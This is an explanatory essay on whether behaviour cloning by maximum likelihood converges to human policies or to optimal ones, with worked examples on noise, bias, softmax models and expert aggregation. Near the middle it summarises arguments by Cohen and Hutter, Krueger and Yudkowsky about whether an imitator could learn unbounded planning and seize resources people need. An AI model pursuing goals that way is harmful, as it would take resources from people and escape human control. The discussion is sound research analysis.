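# Does Maximum-Likelihood Imitation of Human Decisions Recover the Optimal Policy?

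## Policies, rewards and two kinds of human error

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to act from records of how people have acted. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, the system receives many situations, each with the action a person took, and learns to predict the action from the situation without being told which actions are good. It then acts on its own predictions. Engineers train robots this way, and the first stage of training a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next word of text that people wrote, is much the same.

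People make mistakes, and a system that predicts people well will also predict their mistakes. Training a system to imitate human decisions might therefore produce a copy of the person, faults included, or something closer to what the person would have done had they chosen well. Which one it produces depends on the kind of mistake and on what "chosen well" means.

### Policies and rewards

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For example, "On rainy mornings, take the bus with probability 70%, otherwise walk" is part of a policy. Anybody who makes decisions has a policy in this sense, whether or not they could write it down, though economists usually use the word for taxes and regulations (Rawat and Rust, 2026, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). A reward function assigns a number to each action or outcome according to how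 good it is for the person whose preferences are in question. The optimal policy has the highest expected total reward under a stated reward function. A different policy may be optimal under a different reward function, so "optimal" means very little unless the reward function is stated.

The word "total" is needed because most decisions affect later ones. The standard model of such decisions is the Markov decision process. At each step the decision-maker is in some state, takes an action, collects a reward, and moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and the action. These probabilities are called the transitions. A discount factor, applied once per step, usually makes later rewards count for a little less.

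*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) gives a small example in which an animal is either on hard ground or on sand. There is food on the sand, and the only reward is 1 for each step the animal spends staying there. An attempt to move from the hard ground to the sand succeeds 80% of the time, while an animal that tries to stay on the hard ground has a 10% chance of slipping onto the sand. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying on the sand forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. From the hard ground, moving at once is worth about 8.8, and waiting one step before moving is worth about 8.0. Both actions give zero immediate reward, so their values differ only because of where they lead. Below, the value of an action means this kind of total, which includes the discounted rewards that follow.

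The optimal policy always takes the same action in a given state, unless two actions tie exactly. Rawat and Rust remark that this seems to be a problem for the whole framework, since the policies researchers estimate from real people nearly always mix different actions in the same state. A commuter who takes the bus on 70% of rainy mornings is either making mistakes on some of them or responding to something the observer cannot see, such as a sore knee.

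### Maximum likelihood

Behaviour cloning usually finds its policy by maximum likelihood, which means choosing, from the policies the model can represent, the one that gives the observed decisions the highest probability. Suppose the commuter faced ten rainy mornings and took the bus on seven of them. A policy that takes the bus with 50% probability gives that exact sequence of choices a probability of about 0.0010. At 70% the probability reaches its maximum of 0.0022, and at 90% it falls to 0.0005. A policy of always taking the bus gives the sequence zero probability, because the commuter walked on three mornings. So if the bus was the better choice on all ten mornings, maximum likelihood would not select the optimal policy.

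With many situations the calculation multiplies one such probability per decision. In practice programmers maximise the sum of the logarithms, which has its peak in the same place:

$$\sum_i \ln \pi(a_i \mid s_i)$$

Here π is the policy, and aᵢ is the action that the person took in situation sᵢ. No reward appears anywhere in the sum.

Santana writes that behaviour cloning assumes that the expert acts optimally, while Rawat and Rust write that one can learn a decision rule from enough pairs of states and actions without that assumption. These claims concern different steps. A policy can be fitted to poor decisions just as well as to expert ones, and the assumption of competence is needed only when somebody proposes to use the fitted policy as a guide to good action.

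### Three targets

A model can "get human decisions right" in three senses. It can match the person's actual policy, meaning what they do, including their slips. It can also match the policy that is best by the person's own preferences, or the one that is best by some outside standard, such as winning a game or reaching the correct diagnosis. A model can do very well on one of these and badly on another.

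*How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) distinguishes "revealed preferences", the tastes that would rationalise a person's observed actions, from "normative preferences", the person's actual interests. The two often coincide, as when a child picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla because she likes it more. But a worker who puts all her retirement savings into her employer's shares may be acting more from confusion about risk than from a taste for it, since workers in surveys rate their employer's stock, on average, as less risky than a diversified fund.

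Their figures on company retirement plans show how much behaviour can change while people's interests presumably stay the same. At four American firms, between 25% and 43% of employees had joined the plan six months after being hired if they had to sign up. When the firms enrolled people automatically and let them opt out, the figure was between 86% and 96%. A model trained on records from before the switch to automatic enrolment would learn nearly the opposite policy from a model trained on later records, and at most one of those policies can be best for the workers.

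Outside standards are simpler to use, where they exist. In chess the usual reward is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and it can be applied without knowing the player's preferences. But the standard may differ from the player's own. A father who lets his daughter win is playing badly by this standard, even if his moves perfectly serve his own preferences.

People's own preferences can also be unclear. Some people prefer the taste of Pepsi in a blind test but keep buying Coke. Beshears and colleagues are not sure this is a mistake, because if drinking from the Coke bottle makes people feel good, perhaps that feeling should count. Any claim that a person erred depends on some view about which of their wants count.

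### Slips and biases

A random error is a mistake that varies from one occasion or person to the next and tends to cancel out when many decisions are combined. For example, you might put salt in your coffee instead of sugar because the phone rang. Organisations make random errors too. *Noise* (Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, 2016) describes a financial firm whose customer accidentally sent the same application to two of its offices. Staff at both offices were supposed to follow the same guidelines, but they gave very different quotes.

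A systematic bias is a mistake in a consistent direction, and more data of the same kind does not cancel it. Quartz's *Bias isn't the only problem with decision making at your company* describes a bathroom scale that gives a slightly different reading each time you step on it, so the average of several readings is more accurate than the first. If a scale always reads two kilos heavy, the average of a hundred readings is very precise but still two kilos too high.

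Procrastination is an everyday example of bias. Beshears and colleagues consider a task that takes 4 units of effort and brings a benefit of 6 the next day. Without discounting, the task is worth doing. But suppose a present-biased person gives everything after today half the weight of today. When the task is still some way off, she halves both the effort and the benefit, so it looks worth −2 + 3 = +1. On the day itself she counts the effort in full but still halves the benefit, so it looks worth −4 + 3 = −1. She therefore sincerely plans to do the work, then puts it off when the day comes. If she can always reschedule, she keeps putting it off for the same reason. A record of her behaviour would contain a long run of identical decisions, so averaging them would not remove the error.

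Real choices usually contain both kinds of error, sometimes from a single cause. Complicated options add noise because people misjudge what they are worth, and bias because people tend to avoid them. Beshears and colleagues cite a comparison of retirement plans in which the average allocation to shares was 3.3 percentage points lower for every ten extra funds on the menu. Whether an error counts as bias or noise also depends on whose choices are averaged. If a man consistently overpays for wine, his error is a bias in his own records but may be noise in the records of a whole city, where others underpay.

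### A running example

A person repeatedly chooses between two actions, A and B, in two kinds of situation. In both, A is worth 10 to her and B is worth 6. In situation 1 her only errors are slips, and she chooses A 70% of the time. In situation 2 she is biased towards B and chooses A 30% of the time.

| | Situation 1 | Situation 2 | Can an observer see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of A to her | 10 | 10 | No |
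| Value of B to her | 6 | 6 | No |
| How often she chooses A | 70% | 30% | Yes |
| Her average reward | 8.8 | 7.2 | No |
| Reward from always choosing A | 10 | 10 | No |

The values are stipulated rather than measured, and under them every choice of B is a mistake, with no hidden reason, such as a sore knee, to justify it. The optimal policy by her own preferences is to choose A every time in both situations. Her regret is the reward she loses by following her actual policy instead, which is 1.2 per decision in situation 1 and 2.8 in situation 2. An observer sees only the row of percentages. The example has no outside standard, but if it had one, that standard could rank the two actions either way.

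### The softmax choice model

To reason from choices back to values, a researcher needs some account of how values turn into choices. The usual one is the softmax choice model, also called Boltzmann rationality, which Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, describes as the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems on rewards. It makes the probability of an action proportional to the exponential of its value:

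$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(Q(s,a)/T)}{\sum_{b} \exp(Q(s,b)/T)}$$

Q(s,a) is the value of action a in situation s, the sum runs over all available actions b, and T is the temperature. Many papers use 1/T as the parameter instead and call it the "rationality parameter".

At a temperature near zero, the model picks the best action almost every time, and at a very high temperature it picks at random. With values of 10 and 6, a temperature of 1 gives A a probability of 98%, and a temperature of 10 gives it 60%. A temperature of about 4.7 gives 70%, as in situation 1. Engineers use the same setting when they sample from a trained model. They divide the model's scores by the temperature, so a low temperature concentrates the sampling on the most likely action.

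The exponential form has several justifications, and they don't all describe the same kind of person. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) starts from someone who settles for a good enough result, falling short of the best by some average amount, and shows that softmax is the distribution that assumes the least beyond that average shortfall. In the economic models that Rawat and Rust survey, the person makes no mistakes. She sees part of the reward that the observer does not, and if these hidden parts follow a particular bell-like distribution, her choices look exactly like softmax to the observer. We therefore cannot tell from the formula alone whether the 30% of choices that went to B were errors.

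Pitis derives the formula from axioms about how an agent ought to choose. The main axiom for the policy is that the relative odds of two actions should depend only on the difference in their values, so adding another option should not change them. Pitis accepts that this fails when options resemble each other. For example, if a commuter is split evenly between car and bus and a second, identical bus line is added, softmax gives each of the three options a probability of one third. Car use drops from 50% to 33%, even though the new line gives the commuter no reason to drive less.

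Another axiom, that better actions get higher probability, is a more serious limitation here. Situation 2 violates this axiom because A is worth more but she chooses it less often. Softmax gives the better of two actions a probability of at least 50% at every temperature, so raising the temperature to allow for more error only moves the prediction towards 50%. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a fixed rationality parameter treats every departure from the person's real preferences as uniform noise. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) calls for richer models of bounded rationality.

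Softmax can still describe situation 2 if one uses distorted values. Suppose A's benefit arrives tomorrow and B's today, and the person gives tomorrow a fifth of its proper weight. A then feels worth 2 and B feels worth 6, and the same temperature of 4.7 gives a 30% chance of choosing A. (The weight of one half from the procrastination example would only bring A down to about 45%.) But a researcher has to know about the bias already to write down that model.

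### Copying or inferring

A machine can learn to make decisions from a record of a person's choices in two ways. It can fit a policy to the choices by maximum likelihood and follow that policy, which imitates the person without inferring what they value. Or it can use inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward function that would explain the choices, and then compute the optimal policy for that reward.

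Rawat and Rust draw the parallel with economics, where some researchers summarise behaviour and others try to recover the preferences behind it. They give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars so heavily, and with so little variation, that past behaviour is a poor guide to what drivers would do under a lower tax. An estimate of drivers' preferences can supply a prediction, but that prediction is only as reliable as the assumption linking preferences to behaviour, which imitation doesn't need.

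## What a maximum-likelihood imitator converges to

Imitation makes no assumption about what a person wants, so what it learns depends only on the person's choices. Given enough data, a model flexible enough to represent the person's policy learns that policy, including the person's slips and biases at the rates they occur. In the running example, it would choose A 70% of the time in situation 1 and 30% of the time in situation 2. If it acts by sampling from those probabilities, it earns the same average per decision as the person, which is 8.8 in situation 1 and 7.2 in situation 2. Always choosing A would earn 10 in either situation.

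### Why the minimum is the human policy

Maximum likelihood picks the policy with the largest sum of log probabilities. Dividing that sum by the number of decisions and changing its sign gives the average log loss, which training tries to make small. As the decisions accumulate, the average settles at its expected value. For a single situation s, in which the person takes action a with probability p(a|s), the expected log loss splits into two parts:

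$$-\sum_a p(a\mid s)\ln \pi(a\mid s) \;=\; -\sum_a p(a\mid s)\ln p(a\mid s) \;+\; \sum_a p(a\mid s)\ln\frac{p(a\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid s)}$$

The first part is the entropy of the person's choices. It measures how unpredictable the person is, and no model can reduce it. The second part is the KL divergence from the human policy to the model. It can never be negative, because ln x is at most x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Setting x = π/p gives

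$$-\mathrm{KL} \;=\; \sum_a p\,\ln\frac{\pi}{p} \;\le\; \sum_a p\left(\frac{\pi}{p}-1\right) \;\le\; 1-1 \;=\; 0$$

The KL divergence is zero when the model's probabilities equal the person's and positive otherwise, so the expected log loss has its only minimum at the human policy. In situation 1, the entropy is 0.611.

| Model's probability of A | Expected log loss | KL divergence | Average reward |
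|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.082 | 8.0 |
| 70% | 0.611 | 0 | 8.8 |
| 90% | 0.765 | 0.154 | 9.6 |
| 99% | 1.389 | 0.778 | 9.96 |
| 100% | infinite | infinite | 10 |

Above 70%, the reward and the loss rise together, so training pulls the model away from the better policies. In situation 2 the minimum is at 30%. A model that chose A 70% of the time there would earn 8.8 instead of 7.2, and its loss would be 0.950 instead of 0.611. (Always taking the likeliest action, instead of sampling, would earn 10 in situation 1 but only 6 in situation 2.)

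*On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (Yu, 2026) proves the same result for decisions that depend on a whole history of observations, and extends it to world-action models. These are robot controllers that first predict what will happen next, for example by generating a short video, and then pick the action that goes with that prediction. Trained on the same demonstrations, they converge to the same policy as a direct imitator. Suppose that in situation 2 choosing A leads to a good evening and choosing B to a dull one. The person has a good evening 30% of the time, so the model predicts one 30% of the time and then chooses A. To do better, it would have to compare what A and B each lead to, using some stated measure of which outcome is better.

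### What the result assumes

Maximum likelihood can recover the human policy only if the model can represent it. If it can't, the model is misspecified. The econometrician Halbert White showed in 1982 that maximum likelihood still converges to a definite answer in this case, though possibly not the one the researcher wanted. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, reviewing White's later book on the subject, describes that answer as the best approximation to the truth, as measured by KL divergence.

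Suppose a model cannot distinguish the two situations, and situation 1 supplies three quarters of the data. The model must then choose A with the same probability in both. Its expected loss is lowest when that probability is 60%, the share of A among the recorded choices (0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 30%). The model then averages 8.4 in each situation, which is worse than the person's 8.8 in situation 1 and better than her 7.2 in situation 2. Its overall average equals the person's, but only because A is worth the same in both situations. If B were worth 10 and A were worth 6 in situation 2, the person would average 8.8 overall and the model 8.2.

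The imitator also needs enough data. About 3% of ten-decision records from situation 1 contain no B, and from those records maximum likelihood would select the optimal policy by luck. In situation 2, about 3% of such records contain no A, and a model fitted to them would never choose A. With a thousand decisions per situation, the fitted percentage is usually within three percentage points of the true one. More data makes both accidents less likely, but the model still converges to the human percentages.

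The data must cover the situations in which the model will act. The loss averages only over recorded situations, so if the data contain only situations 1 and 2, a policy that matches the person in both has the lowest possible loss, whatever it does in a third.

Finally, training has to find the maximum of the likelihood. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) point out that when a model only has to learn how to weight a fixed set of features, the log-likelihood has a single peak, which simple hill-climbing reaches efficiently. Large neural networks have no such guarantee. Suppose training starts from a model that picks A and B at random and stops halfway, at 60% in situation 1 and 40% in situation 2. The model then earns 8.4 and 7.6, which is less than the person earns in the situation where she beats chance and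 more than she earns in the other.

### When the copy is optimal

If all these conditions hold, and the record includes everything the person based her choices on, the copy has the same regret as the demonstrator. It is therefore optimal only if the demonstrator was already optimal wherever the data reach. For a single decision, this means the person never takes an inferior action in any situation that actually comes up. For a sequence of decisions, the regret adds up along the way:

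$$\text{regret} = \sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

Here γ is the discount factor, Q* is the total reward from taking an action in a situation and behaving optimally afterwards, and V* is the highest total reward available from that situation. The expectation is over the situations the demonstrator visits and the actions they take there. No term can be negative, so one habitual mistake on the demonstrator's usual path makes the regret positive. Mistakes they would make in situations they never reach don't affect it.

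In Santana's example of the animal and the food, an animal that starts on the sand and stays there behaves optimally. A copy of it will also behave optimally if it starts on the sand, but the record of the animal's behavior contains nothing about what to do on the hard ground.

Yu shows that a learner can make up a suboptimal demonstrator's whole shortfall if it knows what every available action leads to and has a stated objective to maximise. The demonstrations don't supply the objective, and they cannot show the effects of actions the person never took.

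If engineers have also recorded outcomes, they can train an imitator on behaviour and outcomes together, then have it predict what a person would do in a case that ends well. This helps, but it generally falls short of the optimal policy. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a three-round card game in which the player picks a diamond or a heart each round. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that begins with a heart wins half the time, and every other sequence loses.

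Players who choose at random win 3/8 of their games, and two thirds of those wins begin with a heart. A model trained on these players and asked for winning play therefore opens with a heart two thirds of the time. It wins 2/3 of its games, far more than the players it learned from, but a player who always picked diamonds would never lose. The model opens with a diamond too rarely because random players who do so usually make a mistake later, even though the model itself would play the remaining rounds perfectly.

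Retraining the model on its own games raises its win rate to 3/4 and then to 5/6. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeating this process converges to the optimal policy. But a model retrained this way is learning from the results of its own actions, which is a form of reinforcement learning.

### Long sequences of decisions

Errors can also compound when an imitator acts many times in a row, because its actions affect what it sees next. A self-driving car that drifts slightly towards the verge is soon in a position that rarely appears in recordings of careful drivers, so its predictions get worse and it drifts further. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that these compounding errors lead to a bound on regret that grows with the square of the horizon (the number of steps).

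Suppose a copy errs with probability 1% at each step and, in the worst case, loses the reward of every step from its first error onwards. On average, it loses about half a step's reward over 10 steps and about 37 steps' reward over 100, so making the task ten times as long makes the loss about seventy times as large.

Foster, Block and Misra showed in 2024 that log loss is much better behaved than this suggests. The probability of a whole sequence of actions is the product of the probabilities at each step, so adding up the logs step by step amounts to maximum likelihood for entire sequences. Rohatgi and colleagues restate the resulting guarantee. If the model is choosing among |Π| candidate policies, one of which is the human policy, then after n recorded sequences, with probability at least 1 − δ,

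$$D^2 \le \frac{2\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

D is the Hellinger distance, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. If we score each complete sequence between 0 and 1, the copy's average score is at most D below the person's. With a million candidate policies, 10,000 recorded sequences and 99% confidence, the gap is at most about 0.06, whether each sequence has ten steps or ten thousand, though longer tasks may need a larger set of candidates. The guarantee compares the copy with the person, so it does not remove the person's own regret.

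Convergence to the human policy also requires that it be among the candidates. Rohatgi and colleagues construct cases in which one candidate is very close to the human policy, yet maximum likelihood selects another whose squared distance from it is larger by a factor that grows at least in proportion to the horizon. They prove that every training objective that sums a separate loss for each step, including the next-word prediction used to train language models, has this weakness. A different estimator avoids the growth in principle but is impractical to compute. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can keep the factor constant, even for the simple models whose likelihood has a single peak.

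Experiments also suggest that misspecification matters more than a shortage of data. In *To Distill or Decide?* (2025), models learned from an expert that saw more of the situation than they did, and their losses grew strongly with the horizon. Earlier experiments on similar tasks, in which the model could represent the expert, found little growth.

Continuous actions, such as steering angles, are harder to imitate than discrete ones. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially with the horizon, even when small disturbances would die out under the expert's control. For example, a deviation that grows by 10% per step is almost 14,000 times larger after 100 steps. With discrete actions, the growth is at most polynomial. If the physical system is itself unstable, no method that learns only from recorded demonstrations can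 avoid exponential growth in general.

Misspecification is also hard to avoid because people respond to more than what is currently in front of them. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) trained policies on 90 simulated robot tasks, with 50 human demonstrations of each, and found that the camera image from ten steps earlier predicted a person's action better than the current image did. If people had acted on the current image alone, it should have predicted their actions at least as well as any earlier image. The earlier image did better partly because people react with a delay.

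People also stick to choices they have already made. Suppose a person in a featureless corridor picks left or right at random and then keeps going that way. An imitator with no memory has no record of which way it was heading, so it picks left or right at random again at every step and wanders back and forth, however much data it was trained on.

Robot engineers often work around this by having the policy predict several actions at once and carry them out before observing again. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) examines why a longer interval between observations can help. Changing whether the demonstrator relied on the past shifted the best interval a lot, while measures against compounding error shifted it only modestly. Compounding error had a large effect only with as few as 100 demonstrations.

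### Information missing from the record

Now suppose the person chooses B in situation 1 deliberately, because she can see something the record leaves out. On 70% of occasions A is worth 10 and B is worth 6. On the other 30% the values are swapped. She can always tell which case she is in, so she chooses the better option every time and earns 10.

Her record still shows A 70% of the time, so the model learns to choose A 70% of the time. Its choices don't depend on which option is right on a given occasion, so it chooses correctly 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time and earns about 8.3. Always choosing A would earn 8.8, so the model does worse than a simple fixed rule even though the demonstrator it imitates is optimal. More data of the same kind would not help, because none of it contains the missing information.

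Douglas and colleagues describe a stock trader who knows whether a share is about to rise or fall, so she always makes a profit. A model trained to imitate her without that information buys or sells at random and profits half the time. Because every trade in its training data was profitable, it also predicts a profit from whichever trade it makes. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) calls such errors delusions, in which a model treats its own action as evidence about the world, as though somebody better informed had chosen it. Douglas and colleagues suggest that language models can make the same error. A model without information about who wrote a research paper might generate the name "Maxwell" and then continue as if somebody who knew the author had supplied it.

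An imitator can sometimes succeed without seeing everything the expert sees. If the commuter chooses bus or car based on the song on the radio, and the song doesn't affect the journey, an imitator that can't hear the radio loses nothing. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, give a test for whether the demonstrations and a researcher's diagram of what influences what are enough for imitation to succeed. When they aren't, imitation may still be possible with more detailed knowledge of the expert's behaviour.

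Past observations can sometimes make up for a cue missing from a model's input. For example, a pricing model without calendar data might still predict holiday demand from a week of rising bookings. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, develops a method for learning such history-dependent policies and derives bounds on how far they can fall short of the expert.

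In other cases the imitator needs to do something that nobody demonstrated. A person who knows where her keys are walks straight to them, but an imitator without that knowledge has to search, and the demonstrations don't show how. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) proposes combining the demonstrations with prior beliefs about the reward, which gives the agent an incentive to explore when imitation alone would leave it stuck.

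*Combining imitation and deep reinforcement learning to human-level performance* (Giammarino, Dunne and colleagues, 2022) describes a virtual foraging experiment in which five volunteers collected coins in a field 160 metres square. The field held 325 coins, 225 of them in four clusters. Each volunteer completed ten eight-minute runs, and the average was about 244 coins per run. The researchers then fitted a neural network to each of the 50 runs by maximum likelihood. None of the resulting policies matched the human results.

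Several of the assumptions fail here. The networks received the forager's position to the nearest metre, whether there was a coin within eight metres, and the direction of the nearest visible coin. Coins disappear once collected, and a person can remember which patches she has cleared, but the networks had no memory. The data were also sparse, with about 3,500 decisions per run after processing for a field of 25,600 one-metre squares. The experiment does not show how much each of these contributed to the shortfall, but the inputs clearly mattered. When the researchers removed the information about nearby coins and left only the position, the imitator did worse in 37 of the 50 cases.

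The 50 policies then trained in the game, with the coins as the reward. After up to ten million steps, 39 of them beat the human average and 31 beat the particular run each had started from. Policies that trained for equally long without first imitating anybody did far worse. So imitation gave a useful starting point, even though it produced poor players on its own. Still, five of the human runs collected more than 85% of the coins, and none of the improved policies did.

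### Situations outside the data

The loss has no term for situations missing from the record, so a model's behaviour in them depends on its design and the details of its training. Suppose a person plans her errands at most five stops ahead, and none of her recorded trips has more than five stops. A model that plans five stops ahead and a model that plans without limit would predict her recorded choices equally well, but they might choose quite different routes on a trip with twenty stops.

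Some researchers worry that a good imitator would learn unlimited planning, which could be dangerous. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter describe a version of this argument that they attribute to the AI researcher David Krueger in 2019. "Achieve X" is often simpler than "achieve X the way a human would". If some of the recorded actions fit the simpler description, a learner that favours simple explanations may adopt it. In similar situations it would then pursue X as effectively as possible, which might involve taking control of resources that people need.

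Cohen and Hutter think a maximum-likelihood imitator of people would not converge to the optimal policy. A model has to account for all of its data, and one that acted like a person in most contexts and like a perfect planner in a few would be oddly complicated. Nobody could avoid that complication by training it on optimal actions alone, since people can't generally recognise which actions are optimal. They add that even very thorough human effort, such as agonising for hours over the wording of a paper, is easy to distinguish from taking over the world to make sure of the result.

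They also respond to Eliezer Yudkowsky's related argument that a model able to simulate human planning must contain a planning routine, which could then start to pursue its own goals. They think the model needs only the kind of planning people do, which they call "a bit lazy, pretty high quality". The model would use the routine's plans to make predictions, and Yudkowsky's argument includes no reason why it would carry them out.

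The mathematics supports Cohen and Hutter where there are data. A planner that always chose A would have an infinite loss if the record contained a single B. Their case is weaker for the errands, where both kinds of planner fit every recorded trip. They argue that if a small change to a model gives a better explanation of the data, an advanced learner will probably find it, but both planners explain trips of five stops or fewer equally well. A large and varied record would probably include some longer trips on which the two differ. How often real training data leave such gaps is an empirical question that neither side's argument settles.

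Even a model that learned to plan might pursue the wrong goal. In situation 2 the person chooses B 70% of the time, so the most obvious goal to infer is one that ranks B above A. An efficient planner with that goal would choose B every time and earn 6, while a model that copied her bias exactly would earn 7.2.

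## When combining many people's choices removes their errors

Most large records of human decisions come from many people, who don't all make the same mistakes. A model fitted to all their choices converges to the average of their policies, so sampling from it gives average results. If the model instead always takes its most likely action, it can outperform every person it learned from, as long as the best action is usually the most common one.

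### Sampling gives the average

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, analyse an idealised case. A number of people, k, whom they call experts, face the same situations, and each recorded decision is equally likely to come from any of them. The model has unlimited data and can represent any policy. Maximum likelihood then converges to the average policy:

$$\bar f(a\mid s)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(a\mid s)$$

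Here fᵢ is the policy of person i. If the model samples from this average, its expected reward is the mean of the experts' expected rewards, so it can't be higher than the best expert's.

Suppose three people in situation 1 of the running example choose A 90%, 70% and 50% of the time, and so earn 9.6, 8.8 and 8.0 per decision. A model fitted to all three chooses A 70% of the time and earns 8.8, which is more than the worst of them earns and less than the best.

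### The likeliest action wins a vote

If the same model always takes its most likely action, it chooses A every time and earns 10, more than any of the three. The average policy gives each action a probability equal to its share of the pooled choices, so its most likely action is the one chosen most often.

Low-temperature sampling does nearly the same thing. At temperature T, the odds of B against A in situation 1 are (3/7) to the power 1/T. These odds are 0.43 at T = 1 and 0.03 at T = 0.25, and they approach zero as T does. Zhang and colleagues prove that sampling beats the best expert at every temperature below some threshold if and only if always choosing the most likely action does.

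Each decision counts as one vote in this election, so people who supply more decisions get more votes. Suppose three people supply equally many decisions. Two of them choose A 55% of the time, and the third chooses it 10% of the time. Two of the three usually choose A, but the average is 40%, so the model picks B.

Taking the most common choice can improve even on a single person's decisions, because she may make the right choice more often than any particular wrong one. Suppose she picks uniformly at random on a fraction ρ of occasions and chooses optimally on the rest. The best action gets its share of the random picks and all of the optimal ones, so it is always her most frequent choice. With 100 actions and ρ at 99%, she takes the best action about 2% of the time and each of the others about 1% of the time. Given enough data, the model's likeliest action is still the right one. Situation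 1 fits this description with ρ at 60%. Statistical models of professionals can outperform the professionals for a similar reason.

People with complementary skills can also correct each other. Suppose ten specialists answer questions with 20 possible answers, and each is always right in a different field and guesses at random in the other nine. On any question, the right answer gets 14.5% of the votes (10% from the specialist and 4.5% from lucky guesses), and each wrong answer gets 4.5%. The most likely answer is therefore right in all ten fields. But if the nine non-specialists all believed the same myth, it would get 90% of the votes.

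Combining choices can remove errors even when the individuals are biased, if their biases differ. Suppose one person errs to the left 60% of the time, another errs to the right 60% of the time, and both are otherwise correct. In the pooled record, the correct action has 40% of the choices and each error has 30%, so the most common choice is correct even though each person is usually wrong.

Zhang and colleagues found the same effect in a simulation. Five experts sorted inputs into ten classes. Each used a different distorted version of the correct rule, and so made its own consistent mistakes. The researchers trained a simple model on 10,000 examples, each labelled by an expert picked at random. The model beat the best of the five when the temperature was low and the experts' rules differed a lot. Their chess models also beat the players they had learned from, but only at low temperature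 and only when those players were fairly weak.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this effect denoising. They tested it in an invented world of about 25,000 entities and 54,500 facts, such as where a character called Glimmerhold died. Each simulated expert had its own version of these facts, in which each fact was correct with a fixed probability and otherwise had one entity swapped for another of the same type. The researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model, on ten million paragraphs that the experts wrote from their versions.

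A model trained on 100 experts, who each had 20% of the facts right, completed over 80% of the facts correctly when it gave its most likely answer. When it sampled at a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of the experts. On a typical fact, about 20 experts give the correct answer, while the other 80 name many different wrong entities. Their answers vary because the simulation draws each expert's errors independently. If all 80 had made the same mistake, the model would have learned that mistake.

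### When people share a bias

In situation 2 the most popular action is the wrong one, so lowering the temperature makes things worse.

| Temperature | Chance of A, situation 1 | Reward, situation 1 | Chance of A, situation 2 | Reward, situation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 8.4 | 40% | 7.6 |
| 1 | 70% | 8.8 | 30% | 7.2 |
| 0.5 | 84% | 9.4 | 16% | 6.6 |
| 0.25 | 97% | 9.9 | 3% | 6.1 |
| Near 0 | 100% | 10 | 0% | 6 |

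Lowering the temperature removes the random errors in situation 1, but in situation 2 it turns a frequent mistake into one the model always makes. The model then earns less than the person's 7.2, while choosing by coin flip would earn 8 there.

If the two situations are equally common, the gains and losses cancel, and the average is 8.0 at every temperature. If situation 1 makes up three quarters of the cases, always taking the most likely action raises the average from 8.4 to 9.0. If situation 2 makes up three quarters, doing so lowers the average from 7.6 to 7.0. The recorded choices don't show which of these mixes applies, because they don't show which action is better.

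Research on group decisions reaches the same conclusion. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) states that a majority vote between two options works well only if individuals are right more often than chance and their errors are not highly correlated. For example, if eleven people err independently, their majority is right 92% of the time when each person is right 70% of the time, but 8% of the time when each is right 30% of the time.

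*Odds Law* (2026) proves a precise version for voters who are independent except for some shared circumstance. As the number of voters grows, the chance that the majority is wrong approaches the chance that the circumstance pushes each voter's accuracy below 50%. Suppose a quarter of cases are like situation 2, and the rest are like situation 1. Then an individual is wrong 40% of the time. The majority in a very large group is wrong 25% of the time, and adding more voters can't reduce this.

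The same paper gives a formula for how many independent voters a correlated group is worth, judged by how much its vote share fluctuates. If γ is the correlation between two voters' errors, n voters are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\gamma}$$

independent ones, which never exceeds 1/γ. In the mixture just described γ is 0.125, so even a million voters are worth no more than eight.

Such correlations can be strong in panels of language models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), which draws on votes from 28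 language models, reports that correlated errors can also change how large a majority a committee should require.

Asking one model repeatedly helps even less if it keeps giving the same answer. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) used models to predict how individual voters would vote. Claude gave the same prediction in all five runs for more than 99% of voters. Llama varied more, but using five runs instead of one made no statistically significant difference to the error for the worst-represented group.

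### When people mostly write about what they know

A copy can also beat the best expert without any vote. The proof that sampling can't achieve this assumes that everyone contributes equally in every situation, but real people don't. Lawyers write more about law than cryptographers do, so a model trained on both will mostly copy lawyers on legal questions. Abreu and colleagues call this selection.

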